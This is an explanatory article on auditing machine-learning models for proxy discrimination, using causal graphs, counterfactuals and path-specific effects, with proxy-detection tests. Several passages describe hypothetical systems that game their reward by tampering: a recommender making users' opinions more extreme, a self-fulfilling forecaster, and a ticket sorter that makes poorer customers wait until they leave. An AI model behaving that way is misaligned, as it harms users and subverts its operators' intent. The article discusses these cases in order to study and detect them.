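# Detecting when a learned model pursues a forbidden goal through correlated proxies

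## What it means to reach a forbidden goal through a proxy

A machine-learning model reaches a forbidden goal through a proxy when its operators have ruled out some variable or outcome as a basis for its decisions, but the model still acts on it through other features that carry the same information. For example, anti-discrimination law bars lenders and employers from deciding by race, but a model that never receives an applicant's race can still decide by it if the applicant's postcode reveals it well enough. Fairness researchers have developed causal methods for measuring this indirect influence, and researchers who study the incentives of artificial agents now use many of them.

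A hypothetical company uses a model to decide the order in which staff answer customer-support tickets. Company policy forbids favouring the wealthy, and the model is never given a customer's wealth. It receives the text of the ticket and the customer's postcode, device and contract tier. Postcode, device and contract tier all correlate with wealth, but the company allows the model to use contract tier because faster answers are part of what customers pay for in a higher tier.

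Ordinary business practice comes close to this case. News4Jax's *Bad customer service?* (2018) described "customer lifetime value", a score that companies base on a person's spending, income and past complaints, and that affects how long a caller stays on hold. The phone a person uses can also indicate their credit risk and income. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), a study of credit scoring from people's digital traces, found that the gap in default rates between iPhone and Android customers is as large as the gap between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. The business school Chicago Booth summarises work by the economists Bertrand and Kamenica in which iPhone ownership was the best single predictor of high income in 2016, at 69 percent.

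### Why hiding wealth is not enough

Withholding the forbidden variable fails as a safeguard because a model can learn to use proxies for it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call this safeguard "fairness through unawareness". Suppose the company trained its ticket model to protect contract renewals, and wealthy customers renew more often. Wealth then helps to predict renewals, so anything that predicts wealth helps too, and the training algorithm gives it weight even if nobody intends this. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that learning can effectively recreate the missing attribute from the others.

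Deleting the suspicious fields may not be enough, because other inputs can reveal the same information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from a lending company, follows earlier work in separating simple proxies, where one feature reveals group membership, from complex ones, where several features reveal it only together. A model that loses the postcode may still use the device, and one that loses both may still use the text of the ticket. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even a basic model can infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine language models on 620 résumés that differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests. The models recovered the intended ethnic or cultural background at an average rate of 0.757. They always succeeded with explicit cues, but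 with the faintest ones the rate ranged from 0.086 to 0.690, depending on the model.

Hiding a protected attribute from a model can even create a harm. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who prices by colour alone overcharges that group. Adding race to a linear regression makes the pricing fair, because the regression subtracts the part of the colour preference that race explains, and what is left tracks aggressiveness.

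### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

Researchers describe what went wrong in such cases using a structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has one equation for each variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and chance. Its causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect and contains no loops. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, and the equation determines whether it does and by how much.

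For the ticket case, with made-up numbers and the ticket text left out, the equations might be:

- postcode affluence = 3 × wealth + a
- device price = 2 × wealth + b
- contract tier = 1 × wealth + c
- priority = 2 × postcode affluence + 1 × device price + 4 × contract tier

Wealth is 0 or 1, and a, b and c stand for everything else that shapes where people live and what they buy. The first three equations describe the world, and the last one is the model.

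An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. Pearl writes do(postcode = p) for setting the postcode to p from outside, which removes every arrow into postcode and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observing a postcode differs from setting it because customers in affluent areas are more often wealthy, and so tend to have more expensive phones and higher tiers. Their postcode, phone and tier all raise their average priority. If an auditor edits just the postcode field, priority changes by only 2 for each point of affluence.

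Tschantz points out an exception: observation and intervention give the same result once someone fixes all of a model's inputs, because no associated feature is left to carry extra information. An auditor with access to the ticket model can therefore learn how it responds to any complete set of inputs by running it, without a theory of how wealth shapes postcodes. The auditor does need that theory to answer questions about wealth itself.

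A counterfactual is such a question about one particular customer: what priority would this person have had if they had been wealthy? Kusner and colleagues compute the answer in three steps. For example, a customer who is not wealthy might have postcode affluence 1, device price 0 and tier 2, which give a priority of 10.

1. *Abduction* works back from the record to the chance terms. Here a = 1, b = 0 and c = 2.
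2. *Action* sets wealth to 1.
3. *Prediction* runs the equations forward with the same chance terms. Postcode affluence becomes 4, device price 2 and tier 3, and priority rises to 22.

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if this kind of change does not alter the distribution of its output. The ticket model fails this test by 12 points, but 4 of those points come through the contract tier, which the company allows. The other 8 come through postcode and device. They are a path-specific effect, the part of a change that travels only along chosen causal paths.

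All this depends on the first three equations, which nobody can determine from the model. If wealth raised postcode affluence by 1 instead of 3, the same customer's counterfactual priority would be 18. An auditor also can't randomly assign wealth to measure its effects. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, raise this difficulty for race and gender, where it is hard even to define an intervention. They recommend distinguishing the attribute from its proxies, such as a name, because someone can change the proxies directly.

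### Correlation, reliance and pursuit

Auditors of such a model can claim that its decisions correlate with wealth, that it relies on proxies for wealth, or that it pursues the goal of serving the wealthy, often without noticing which claim they are making.

Correlation is the easiest claim to show. It takes a record of priorities and some measure of wealth for a sample of customers. If the wealthy wait less, the claim is true, but it is weak, because a model that looked only at contract tier would still put them 4 points ahead in the example above. Kilbertus and colleagues use the term "resolving variable" for something like the tier, which the forbidden attribute influences in a way that people accept. Their example is department choice at the University of California, Berkeley, whose 1973 admissions data showed a lower acceptance rate for women. Women had applied to more competitive departments,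 and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion computed from observed data alone can settle in general whether an attribute influences a decision along a path that no resolving variable blocks, because two different causal graphs can produce identical data. The proof needs a causal link that leaves no statistical trace where one would expect it, and they argue that such cases arise naturally when people design predictors.

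The absence of a correlation doesn't rule out a forbidden goal either. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct an example in which a system decides which teachers to fire. It fires teachers with weak incoming classes and teachers with strong ones at the same rate, 5.8 percent. However, school location affects both the classes and the firings. Intervening on class level and averaging over locations gives firing rates of 13 percent for weak classes and about 4.4 percent for strong ones. The system fires teachers in rich neighbourhoods who get weak classes at a high rate, but there are too few of them for this to show in the raw rates.

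Reliance is how much the decision changes when the auditor changes the proxies and holds everything else fixed. To measure it, the auditor runs the model twice on the same ticket, once with a modest postcode and an old phone and once with an affluent postcode and a new phone. This requires no data on anyone's wealth. Showing that the model could work out who is wealthy is not enough to establish reliance. The models in Chen and Xiao's study readily recovered candidates' backgrounds, but they gave minority candidates suitability scores within 0.13 points of their Anglo counterparts on a 100-point scale. That is only modest reassurance, because the scores bunched together and most of the models shortlisted everybody, so the test had little power to detect a small effect.

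Even solid evidence that a model relies on a proxy doesn't show why it does. Perhaps the company's iPhone app has a billing fault, and the model moves iPhone tickets up because they are urgent. Tschantz gives a medical example. A test for the sickle-cell gene variant correlates with race, but a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia uses the test because the variant causes the disease. A model may also rely on a proxy for no good reason. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), language models compared simulated patients whose records contained fields tied to a hidden group. The models relied on those fields more than a statistical reference did when the fields predicted nothing, and adjusted less than the reference as the fields became informative. A system that used the fields because they helped would not behave this way.

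A model pursues a forbidden goal if it relies on a proxy because the proxy serves that goal, so that it would switch to another proxy if the first stopped working. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use an example to show why the causal path alone is not enough to identify pursuit. Two universities both consider an applicant's choice of department in admissions. One does so to fill each department with the right number of students. The other covertly wants to skew the gender balance and uses department as a proxy for gender. The path from gender through department to admission is the same in both, so an outsider who does not know their objectives may be unable to tell them apart.

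A change in circumstances would distinguish the two universities. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) describes agents as systems that "do things for reasons", meaning that they would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. If women and men began to choose departments in equal proportions, the second university would have to look for another proxy, while the first would carry on as before. A similar test can work for the ticket sorter. Suppose it is a language model that reads the whole customer record. The auditor can supply records in which the postcode belongs to a billing centre, and so no longer indicates wealth, while a new field for the type of payment card separates rich customers from poor. If the model stops using the postcode and starts using the card type, that is evidence that it is pursuing the forbidden goal. If it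 keeps favouring affluent postcodes, its reliance on them looks more like a leftover of training.

A simple scoring formula cannot switch, because its weights are fixed, so we have to examine the process that trained it instead. Tschantz sketches an experiment that trains models on some data sets in which the proxy can stand in for the forbidden variable and on others in which it cannot, then checks whether the models use the proxy only in the first case. He warns that there is no canonical way to alter a data set so that the proxy can no longer stand in for the variable. Another difficulty is that removing the association between postcode and wealth will usually also remove the association between postcode and renewals, and a learner may then ignore postcode simply because it no longer predicts renewals. A convincing experiment has to remove the first association while preserving the second.

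### Forbidden variables upstream and downstream of the decision

So far, the forbidden variable has always come before the decision. Wealth affects a person's postcode, which the model receives as input. Protected attributes in fairness research also come before the decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the grades, so the most accurate predictor may have to respond to race even though race is not one of its inputs. The example assumes that gender does not affect grades, so an optimal predictor can ignore it.

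The forbidden variable can also come after the decision, as something the system changes to get its reward. The same paper describes a recommender that earns reward for clicks. Its designers are happy for it to match posts to a user's interests, but they do not want it to make the user's opinions more extreme so that clicks become easier to predict. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) states that this problem requires the agent to have both the ability to influence the variable and a motive to do so, which is roughly what the literature calls a control incentive. A system that only answers questions can also meet this condition. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper considers a forecaster that earns reward for correct answers. If investors trust its prediction that a company will fail, the prediction may bring the company down and so make itself correct.

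The ticket model also has a downstream version, in which its reward is the average score on customer satisfaction surveys. If the model keeps discontented customers on cheap plans waiting long enough, some will cancel. They then stop filling in surveys, so the average goes up. The forbidden outcome is now that poorer customers leave, and the model causes it by making them wait.

An auditor can test an upstream variable by editing the inputs and observing how the ranking changes. For a downstream variable, running the model on edited records is not enough, because the ranking affects the variable through what customers do. The auditor has to change the ranking, observe how customers respond, and then check whether the reward depended on that response.

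### How fairness and agent research came to share these tools

Pearl used causal graphs to analyse the Berkeley admissions case well before machine-learning researchers took up the approach. Kilbertus and colleagues trace path-specific effects back to his commentary, and also mention earlier causal work on finding discrimination in existing data sets. In 2017, their paper and one by Kusner and colleagues applied the approach to designing predictors. Kusner and colleagues define fairness for each individual, which requires counterfactuals about single people. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid such counterfactuals by working with interventions on proxies.

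Research on agents started from influence diagrams, which decision analysts had used since the 1980s to help people choose well. An influence diagram is a graph with special nodes for decisions and for the rewards they aim at. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind gave every arrow a causal meaning and used the diagrams to predict which variables a system would benefit from observing or controlling. They cited both 2017 papers, and their examples again included Berkeley, to illustrate fairness, and the self-fulfilling forecaster. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) corrected the definitions, which had wrongly counted incentives to bring about events that the agent could not feasibly achieve.

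In 2021, Everitt and colleagues formally linked incentives to counterfactual fairness by combining influence diagrams with structural causal models. They say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on that variable. They prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair in Kusner's sense. Because the theorem concerns optimal policies, it can be used to predict what training pushes towards, but not to show that a particular model is unfair. A 2023 tutorial by Carey and colleagues likewise treats auditing a fixed model and auditing a training procedure as different tasks.

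## Choosing the forbidden paths and computing their effect

Before auditors can measure forbidden influence, they have to decide which causal paths from the forbidden variable to the decision are not allowed. In the ticket example, the company permits the path from wealth through contract tier and forbids the paths through postcode and device.

### Changing wealth along some paths only

A path-specific effect is the difference between the model's decisions on two versions of the same case, usually averaged over many cases. In the first version, the forbidden variable keeps its original value. In the second, it takes a new value along the chosen paths and keeps the original value along all the others.

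The second version requires someone to be wealthy when we work out their postcode and poor when we work out their contract. Nobody is both, but Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use smoking to show how something similar can happen. Suppose that smoke causes lung cancer, while nicotine affects health in other ways. Someone who wears a nicotine patch has a smoker's nicotine intake but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. If Y is health, M is lung cancer, a is smoking and a′ is not smoking, the patch wearer's health is Y(a, M(a′)), the value Y would have if the person smoked but M had the value it would have had if they did not. Researchers call this a nested counterfactual because it contains a second counterfactual, M(a′).

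With more variables it becomes easy to get the nesting wrong. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, set out a rule for it, which they take from earlier work by Shpitser. The auditor draws the causal graph, marks every arrow on a chosen path, and works backwards from the decision:

1. List the direct causes of the decision.
2. If a cause is the forbidden variable itself, give it the new value if its arrow is marked and the old value if not.
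3. If a cause is some other variable and its arrow is unmarked, give it the value it would have had if the forbidden variable had kept its old value.
4. If a cause is some other variable and its arrow is marked, list that variable's own direct causes and apply steps 2 to 4 to them.

Here is the ticket model again, with a new set of made-up numbers and with wealth on a continuous scale:

- contract tier = 0.5 × wealth + c
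- postcode score = 0.8 × wealth + a
- device score = 0.6 × wealth + b
- priority = 2 × contract tier + 1 × postcode score + 0.5 × device score

Priority has three direct causes: tier, postcode and device. The arrow from tier to priority is unmarked, so tier takes the value it would have under the old level of wealth. The arrows from postcode and device to priority are marked, so the auditor checks the arrows leading into each of them. The arrows from wealth to postcode and device are also marked, so both take the values they would have under the new level of wealth. The nested counterfactual is priority(tier(old), postcode(new), device(new)).

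For example, a customer with wealth 0, tier 1, postcode score 1 and device score 2 has priority 4. Raising wealth by one unit along the forbidden paths raises the postcode score to 1.8 and the device score to 2.6, but leaves the tier at 1. Priority rises to 5.1, so the forbidden effect is 1.1. Raising wealth by one unit along every path also raises the tier to 1.5, which brings priority to 6.1, so the total effect is 2.1.

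| Path | Calculation | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| wealth → tier → priority | 0.5 × 2 | 1.0 | permitted |
| wealth → postcode → priority | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 | forbidden |
| wealth → device → priority | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | forbidden |

As the table shows, an auditor can get the same answer by multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding up the paths. Sewall Wright introduced this method, path analysis, in the 1920s, and it works only when the equations are linear. Suppose the model multiplied tier by postcode score instead of adding them. A customer with 1 on both would start at a priority of 1. Raising only the postcode score to 1.8 adds 0.8, and raising only the tier to 1.5 adds 0.5, but raising both adds 1.7. The extra 0.4 comes from changing both together. An auditor who holds tier at its old value will report a postcode effect of 0.8, and one who holds it at its new value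 will report 1.2, so the report has to state which tier value the auditor used.

In each calculation, only the second number, the model's reliance on the feature, depends on the model. If expensive phones became equally common at every income, the forbidden effect would drop from 1.1 to 0.8 without any change to the model.

### Why the total effect is not enough

The total effect of wealth is 2.1. A model that didn't use postcode or device and gave 4.2 points for each tier would have the same total effect, all of it permitted. The company therefore can't tell from the total whether its model broke the rule.

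Requiring the total effect to be zero makes the test worse, because a model that follows the policy perfectly can fail it. Suppose the company removes postcode and device from the formula. The total effect is still 1.0, because wealthier customers buy higher tiers. To pass, the company could also drop contract tier, but then customers would no longer get the faster answers they paid for. Alternatively, it could keep the tier and subtract 1.25 points for each point of postcode score. That would bring the total to zero, but it would use a banned proxy to penalise people for living in affluent areas.

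A similar problem affects the raw gap between groups, which many training methods try to remove. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that training a predictor until this gap is zero is almost never enough to control the effects along the separate causal paths.

The effects of different forbidden paths can also cancel each other out, for example if a model rewards affluent postcodes and penalises expensive phones, so it is safer to report each path separately. Effects that cancel across people are harder to spot. Kusner and colleagues note that the average effect can be zero even when a system strongly favours half the population and strongly disfavours the other half, which is one reason they define fairness for individuals.

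### Three ways to set the standard

Kusner and colleagues' own criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires a zero total effect for every individual, so it would ban the path through contract tier. Its advantage is that nobody has to defend a list of permitted paths, any of which past injustice may have tainted. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults. If prejudiced employers keep members of some group out of work, group membership causes defaults, and even a perfectly accurate prediction passes the prejudice on.

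The simplest way to satisfy this criterion is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, but often there are none. When Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades at US law schools, they believed that race and sex had influenced every feature in their data, so they estimated hidden quantities such as a student's knowledge and predicted from those. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 with all features to 0.918 or 0.929, depending on how strong their assumptions were.

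Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination more narrowly, as an effect along forbidden paths. They argue that this fits intuition and the law, and cite a 1996 US appeals court ruling. The court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Keeping everything else the same means keeping the person's qualifications at their original values, which is a nested counterfactual. To build a fair model, Nabi and Shpitser limit the average forbidden effect and look for the probability distribution within those limits that is closest to the data.

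Chiappa and Gillam apply the same idea to individuals. They call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. They correct the model's inputs instead of constraining the model. In the ticket case, this would mean subtracting 0.8 × wealth from each customer's postcode score and 0.6 × wealth from the device score. The model could then still use whatever postcode reveals apart from wealth.

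Keeping this extra information helps accuracy. On a standard data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, Chiappa and Gillam report that Nabi and Shpitser's approach lowers accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Their own method stayed near 80 percent for much of training, but fell to the level of a trivial classifier with further training. The correction requires each person's value of the protected attribute and roughly correct equations. If the equations are wrong, the result of the subtraction still contains information about the attribute.

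Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, start from the gap that people actually observe and divide it into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The direct part travels straight from the attribute to the decision. The indirect part passes through mediators, the variables that the attribute affects on the way. The spurious part comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision. For two groups x₀ and x₁, mediators W and a decision y, the formula is:

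P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀) = DE − IE − SE

- DE = P(y under x₁ with W as under x₀ | x₀) − P(y under x₀ | x₀)
- IE = P(y under x₁ with W as under x₀ | x₀) − P(y under x₁ | x₀)
- SE = P(y under x₁ | x₀) − P(y under x₁ | x₁)

"Under x₁" means someone sets the attribute to x₁, and the part after the bar is the group people actually belong to. Substituting the three definitions into the formula cancels everything except the observed gap. IE and SE have minus signs because they measure the change in the opposite direction, from x₁ to x₀.

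Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious part with a company that hires only on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers and non-believers get jobs at very different rates, but religion has no effect on hiring. The established causal measures are all zero, so an expert witness who relied on them could not explain the gap.

The ticket model could have a spurious part too. Suppose that older customers tend to be wealthier and have older accounts, and that the model also gives points for account age. If this adds 0.4 points to the gap for each unit of wealth, customers one unit apart will differ by 2.5 points on average. Of this gap, 2.1 points are indirect, 0.4 are spurious, and none are direct, because the model never receives wealth. The company can now explain the whole gap if a customer complains. But the auditor still has to split the indirect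 part path by path, because contract tier and postcode are both mediators and the indirect part mixes permitted and forbidden influence.

### Business necessity as a permitted path

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer uses the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group. Disparate treatment roughly corresponds to the direct path. In a disparate impact case, the employer may be able to justify a practice that correlates with the attribute by showing that the business needs it. This defence, called business necessity or job-relatedness, is the law's version of a permitted path. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not cover wealth, only race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but the ticket company can apply the same reasoning to its own rule.

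Whether a path counts as necessary depends on the job. Nabi and Shpitser note that a fitness test may be appropriate for hiring construction workers but not accountants, although the path from gender through the test to the decision is the same in both cases. Causal paths also match legal standards imperfectly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, note that Title VII prohibits practices in which a protected attribute was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part. They consider the direct effect at best an incomplete translation of that standard.

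A permitted path can still carry too much influence. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose that the effect along a forbidden path should be zero, while the effect along a permitted path should equal the attribute's effect on the real outcome along that path. The ticket company could use its contracts as the standard. If they entitle customers to 2 points for each tier, the permitted effect should be 1.0. A model that gave 5 points for each tier would have a permitted effect of 2.5, and could favour the wealthy without using a forbidden proxy. Auditors who suspect a forbidden goal should therefore measure the effects along permitted paths as well.

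Plečko and Bareinboim tried their test on COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. They imagined a court that allowed racial differences only if they came from age and gender. Race had a direct effect of 6 percentage points on the score, with a margin of error of 3, but almost none on actual reoffending. Its effect on the score through criminal record was 7.7 points, so the score failed on both forbidden paths. The part associated with age and gender was 3.8 points for the score and 3.2 for actual reoffending, close enough to pass. They call the imagined court's choice arbitrary, but it determines what each effect is compared with. If the court had also permitted criminal record, the auditor would have compared the 7.7 points with the 5.1 points found for actual reoffending instead of with zero.

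### How the graph can be wrong

In the ticket calculation, wealth affected contract tier directly. Suppose instead that part of the effect comes from salespeople who promote higher tiers in affluent areas, so that tier = 0.3 × wealth + 0.25 × postcode score + c. A one-unit rise in wealth still raises the tier by 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the total effect on priority is still 2.1. But there is now a fourth path, from wealth through postcode and tier to priority, with an effect of 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.4.

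The company must decide whether to permit that path. If it forbids the path, because it never meant to reward customers for where its salespeople went, the recursive rule gives priority(tier(old, postcode(new)), postcode(new), device(new)). The forbidden effect is then 1.5 and the permitted effect is 0.6. If the company permits the path but still forbids the model to use postcode directly, postcode must take its old value on one path and its new value on another, which can make the effect impossible to determine from data.

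Data can rule out some graphs but will rarely leave only one. Kusner and colleagues warn that even experiments on every variable could not confirm a set of structural equations, because infinitely many sets fit the same results. They recommend treating the equations as provisional and mention a method for enforcing approximate fairness under several competing models at once. An auditor can similarly calculate the forbidden effect under each defensible graph and report the range, which would be 1.1 to 1.5 for the ticket model.

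Fairness graphs usually show nothing that causes the protected attribute and treat the chance terms as independent of one another. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that these two assumptions together imply a condition that normally holds only in a randomised trial. In data on law school applicants, they imply that if the men had been born female, they would on average look just like the women who applied. But some of those men, if born female, might have been steered away from law and never taken the admissions test.

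The same assumption can produce plainly unfair counterfactuals. Fawkes and colleagues describe an applicant who reaches law school despite a disability that halves their working hours. This person is probably exceptional, but the standard model treats them as an average applicant without the disability. The ticket data could mislead similarly because they include only people who submit tickets. If most wealthy customers call an account manager instead, the wealthy customers in the data are unusual, and estimates based on them may be wrong for everyone else.

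### Whether an attribute can change by itself

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object more basically to the assumption of modularity in causal graphs, which is that someone could alter one causal link without disturbing the others. A graph of the Berkeley admissions case shows sex and department choice as separate variables joined by an arrow. This treats sex as a trait like shoe size, which exists by itself and then affects the person's life. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status, and that without them, the remaining physical trait would lack the meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They suggest diagramming what makes up a social category and debating fairness on that basis.

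Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They interpret an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. Another reply is to ask about perceived race, which fits Kilbertus and colleagues' advice to work with proxies such as names. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, 2022) say that this can sometimes avoid the difficulty, but it answers a narrower question. Changing the name on an application shows how an employer reacts to the name, but not how race affected the applicant's schooling or address.

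Wealth is easier to imagine changing, since people inherit money and lose it. But a house in an expensive area may be a large part of its owner's wealth, so postcode may also affect wealth. The effect of wealth on postcode also depends on how someone became rich. Someone who won the lottery last month probably has the same postcode as before, while someone born rich may have lived in affluent areas all their life, so the figure of 0.8 can't be right for both.

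*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) draws on philosophy and social science to offer principles for making such hidden assumptions explicit. This does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, but it would at least require an auditor to say which change in wealth the numbers refer to. The objection also does not affect tests of reliance, because an auditor can edit the postcode in a ticket without deciding what wealth is.

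### What the constraints cost

To study what happens when institutions build these criteria into their decisions, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants, in which one racial group had fewer educational opportunities and so lower preparation and test scores. For each criterion they examined, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They also proved that, for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness has an alternative that would be preferred by everyone who values graduation and is neutral or positive about diversity.

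In their example, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness force the college to admit students by lottery. The proof starts with the applicant who has the best chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance across all the scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group with one of those scores must have the same chance. If every score is possible, this includes the whole group, and repeating the argument from that group shows that everyone in the first group has the same chance too.

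The argument depends on two conditions. First, the criterion must hold for every combination of observed features. Looser versions avoid the lottery, although better policies usually still exist. Second, a change of race must be able to affect applicants' scores in different ways. If it shifted every score by the same number of points, the college could simply set a different cut-off for each group. The ticket equations have this kind of uniform effect, because a unit of wealth adds 0.8 to everyone's postcode score. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect uniform effects to be rare in practice, and not every real customer who becomes richer moves house.

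If wealth does affect customers differently, similar reasoning suggests that a ticket model with no forbidden effect would have to rely on contract tier and whatever wealth does not influence, which is close to what the company wanted. The college result looks absurd because test scores are the only academic information the college has, and the forbidden path runs through them. That result is a strong argument against automatically requiring zero effect when designing a model, but the effect is still just as useful for measuring what a model does.

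A company can also estimate how much accuracy it would lose by closing each path. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) divide the total loss into a contribution from each path and compare each contribution with the reduction in the gap between groups. On several real data sets, they found that fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension. These figures can matter in court, where a business-necessity argument typically has to show that no less discriminatory practice would work as well. Plečko and Bareinboim report that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a justification.

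## Finding proxies that can replace one another

The company has forbidden the paths through postcode and device, but a model that loses one proxy for wealth can use others instead. An auditor who examines inputs only one at a time can miss this substitution.

### What makes a feature a proxy

People use the word "proxy" in several senses. Tschantz breaks them down into seven elements, which are relations between a forbidden variable (the target), a proxy and a model's decision. In his view, the case for calling something proxy discrimination gets stronger as more of these elements hold, but he does not think any particular set of them is decisive.

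| Element | In the ticket case |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Postcode reveals wealth |
| Use | Postcode affects priority |
| Target unused | The model does not use wealth itself |
| Impact on outcomes | Wealthy customers get different priority overall |
| Consequential use | The model's use of postcode causes that difference |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses postcode because it reveals wealth |
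| Substituting | The model uses postcode because it lacks wealth |

Consequential use, capacity-induced use and substituting are second-order relations, in which one relation causes another. They are harder to prove because the auditor has to change one relation and see whether the other changes too. For example, Tschantz suggests testing for consequential use by taking many data sets, blanking out the proxy in a random half of them, and checking whether the gap between groups shrinks. The auditor can keep the model fixed to study that model, or retrain it to study the training algorithm.

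Capacity-induced use and substituting come closest to pursuit. A model that pursues the goal of favouring the wealthy uses postcode because it reveals wealth, and would probably drop postcode if it had wealth as an input. The two elements usually occur together, but Tschantz gives examples of each without the other. Ridge regression, a training method that spreads weight over every helpful input, would use postcode even if it also had wealth, which is capacity-induced use without substituting. A model that only has to reach a certain accuracy might show substituting without capacity-induced use, by turning to an expensive feature after losing a cheap one even if the two are unrelated.

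Finding both elements does not prove pursuit. The ticket model trained to protect contract renewals would show both because wealthy customers renew more often. To show pursuit, the auditor would need evidence that the model keeps tracking wealth when wealth no longer predicts renewals.

A simple way to test whether postcode substitutes for wealth is to train the model with and without wealth as an input, then compare the weight each version gives to postcode. If the weight is lower when wealth is included, postcode was substituting for it. Tschantz warns that this test can fail when two inputs are equally informative. Ridge regression then gives each half the weight, so either one looks like a proxy for the other, depending on which the auditor treats as the target. Lasso regression, which tends to drop surplus inputs, may give either one a weight of zero.

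### Why correlation accuses too many features

Capacity is the easiest element to find, and almost every feature has some. Tschantz worries that auditors could go "proxy fishing", because they have many ways to measure an association. A feature might be unrelated to the target worldwide, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. The association also depends on the model's other inputs. The language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better if the model also has their country of residence. With enough other features to condition on, an auditor will find some subgroup in which the association appears by chance.

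Deleting every correlated feature would also remove useful information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an argument by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who use "redundant encodings" for cases where other data happen to encode membership of a protected group. They point out that many of these data are also relevant to the decision. In the ticket case, a strict rule against correlation would remove even the permitted contract tier.

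In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) treat a feature as grounds for a claim of direct discrimination under European Union law only if it can reveal a protected characteristic and the model uses that information. They note that a photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a face-recognition model does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

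### Testing whether some values give the variable away

A feature can have a low overall association with the target even when one of its values strongly predicts the target. Weerts and colleagues measured the association between sex and relationship to the householder in Adult, a standard data set of about 48,000 people from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information, which indicates how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The result was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were male. The overall figure was low because other categories, such as "not in family", contained many men and many women.

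Sharma proposes a test based on the most revealing part of a feature. The auditor divides the feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the phone price range, and calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group in question. The test flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T.

The threshold has to depend on how common the group is. With a fixed threshold of 95 percent, a feature could hardly ever count as a proxy for a rare group. Sharma fixes the strength of the evidence instead, using the Bayes factor B. This is how many times more likely a group member is than a non-member to fall in the region. If π is the group's share of the whole population, the threshold is:

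T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, T is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population, but 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. Suppose 3 percent of the ticket company's customers are wealthy, but 40 percent of those who own a certain phone are. The test flags the phone because a wealthy customer is about 22 times as likely as anyone else to own one, even though most of its owners are not wealthy. A fixed 95 percent threshold would require a Bayes factor of 614 for this group.

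In simulated data with a group share of 20 percent, Sharma concentrated group members in a small pocket of a feature's range. At one setting, the highest regional share was 0.86, above the threshold of 0.826, while the ordinary correlation was 0.02. On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female.

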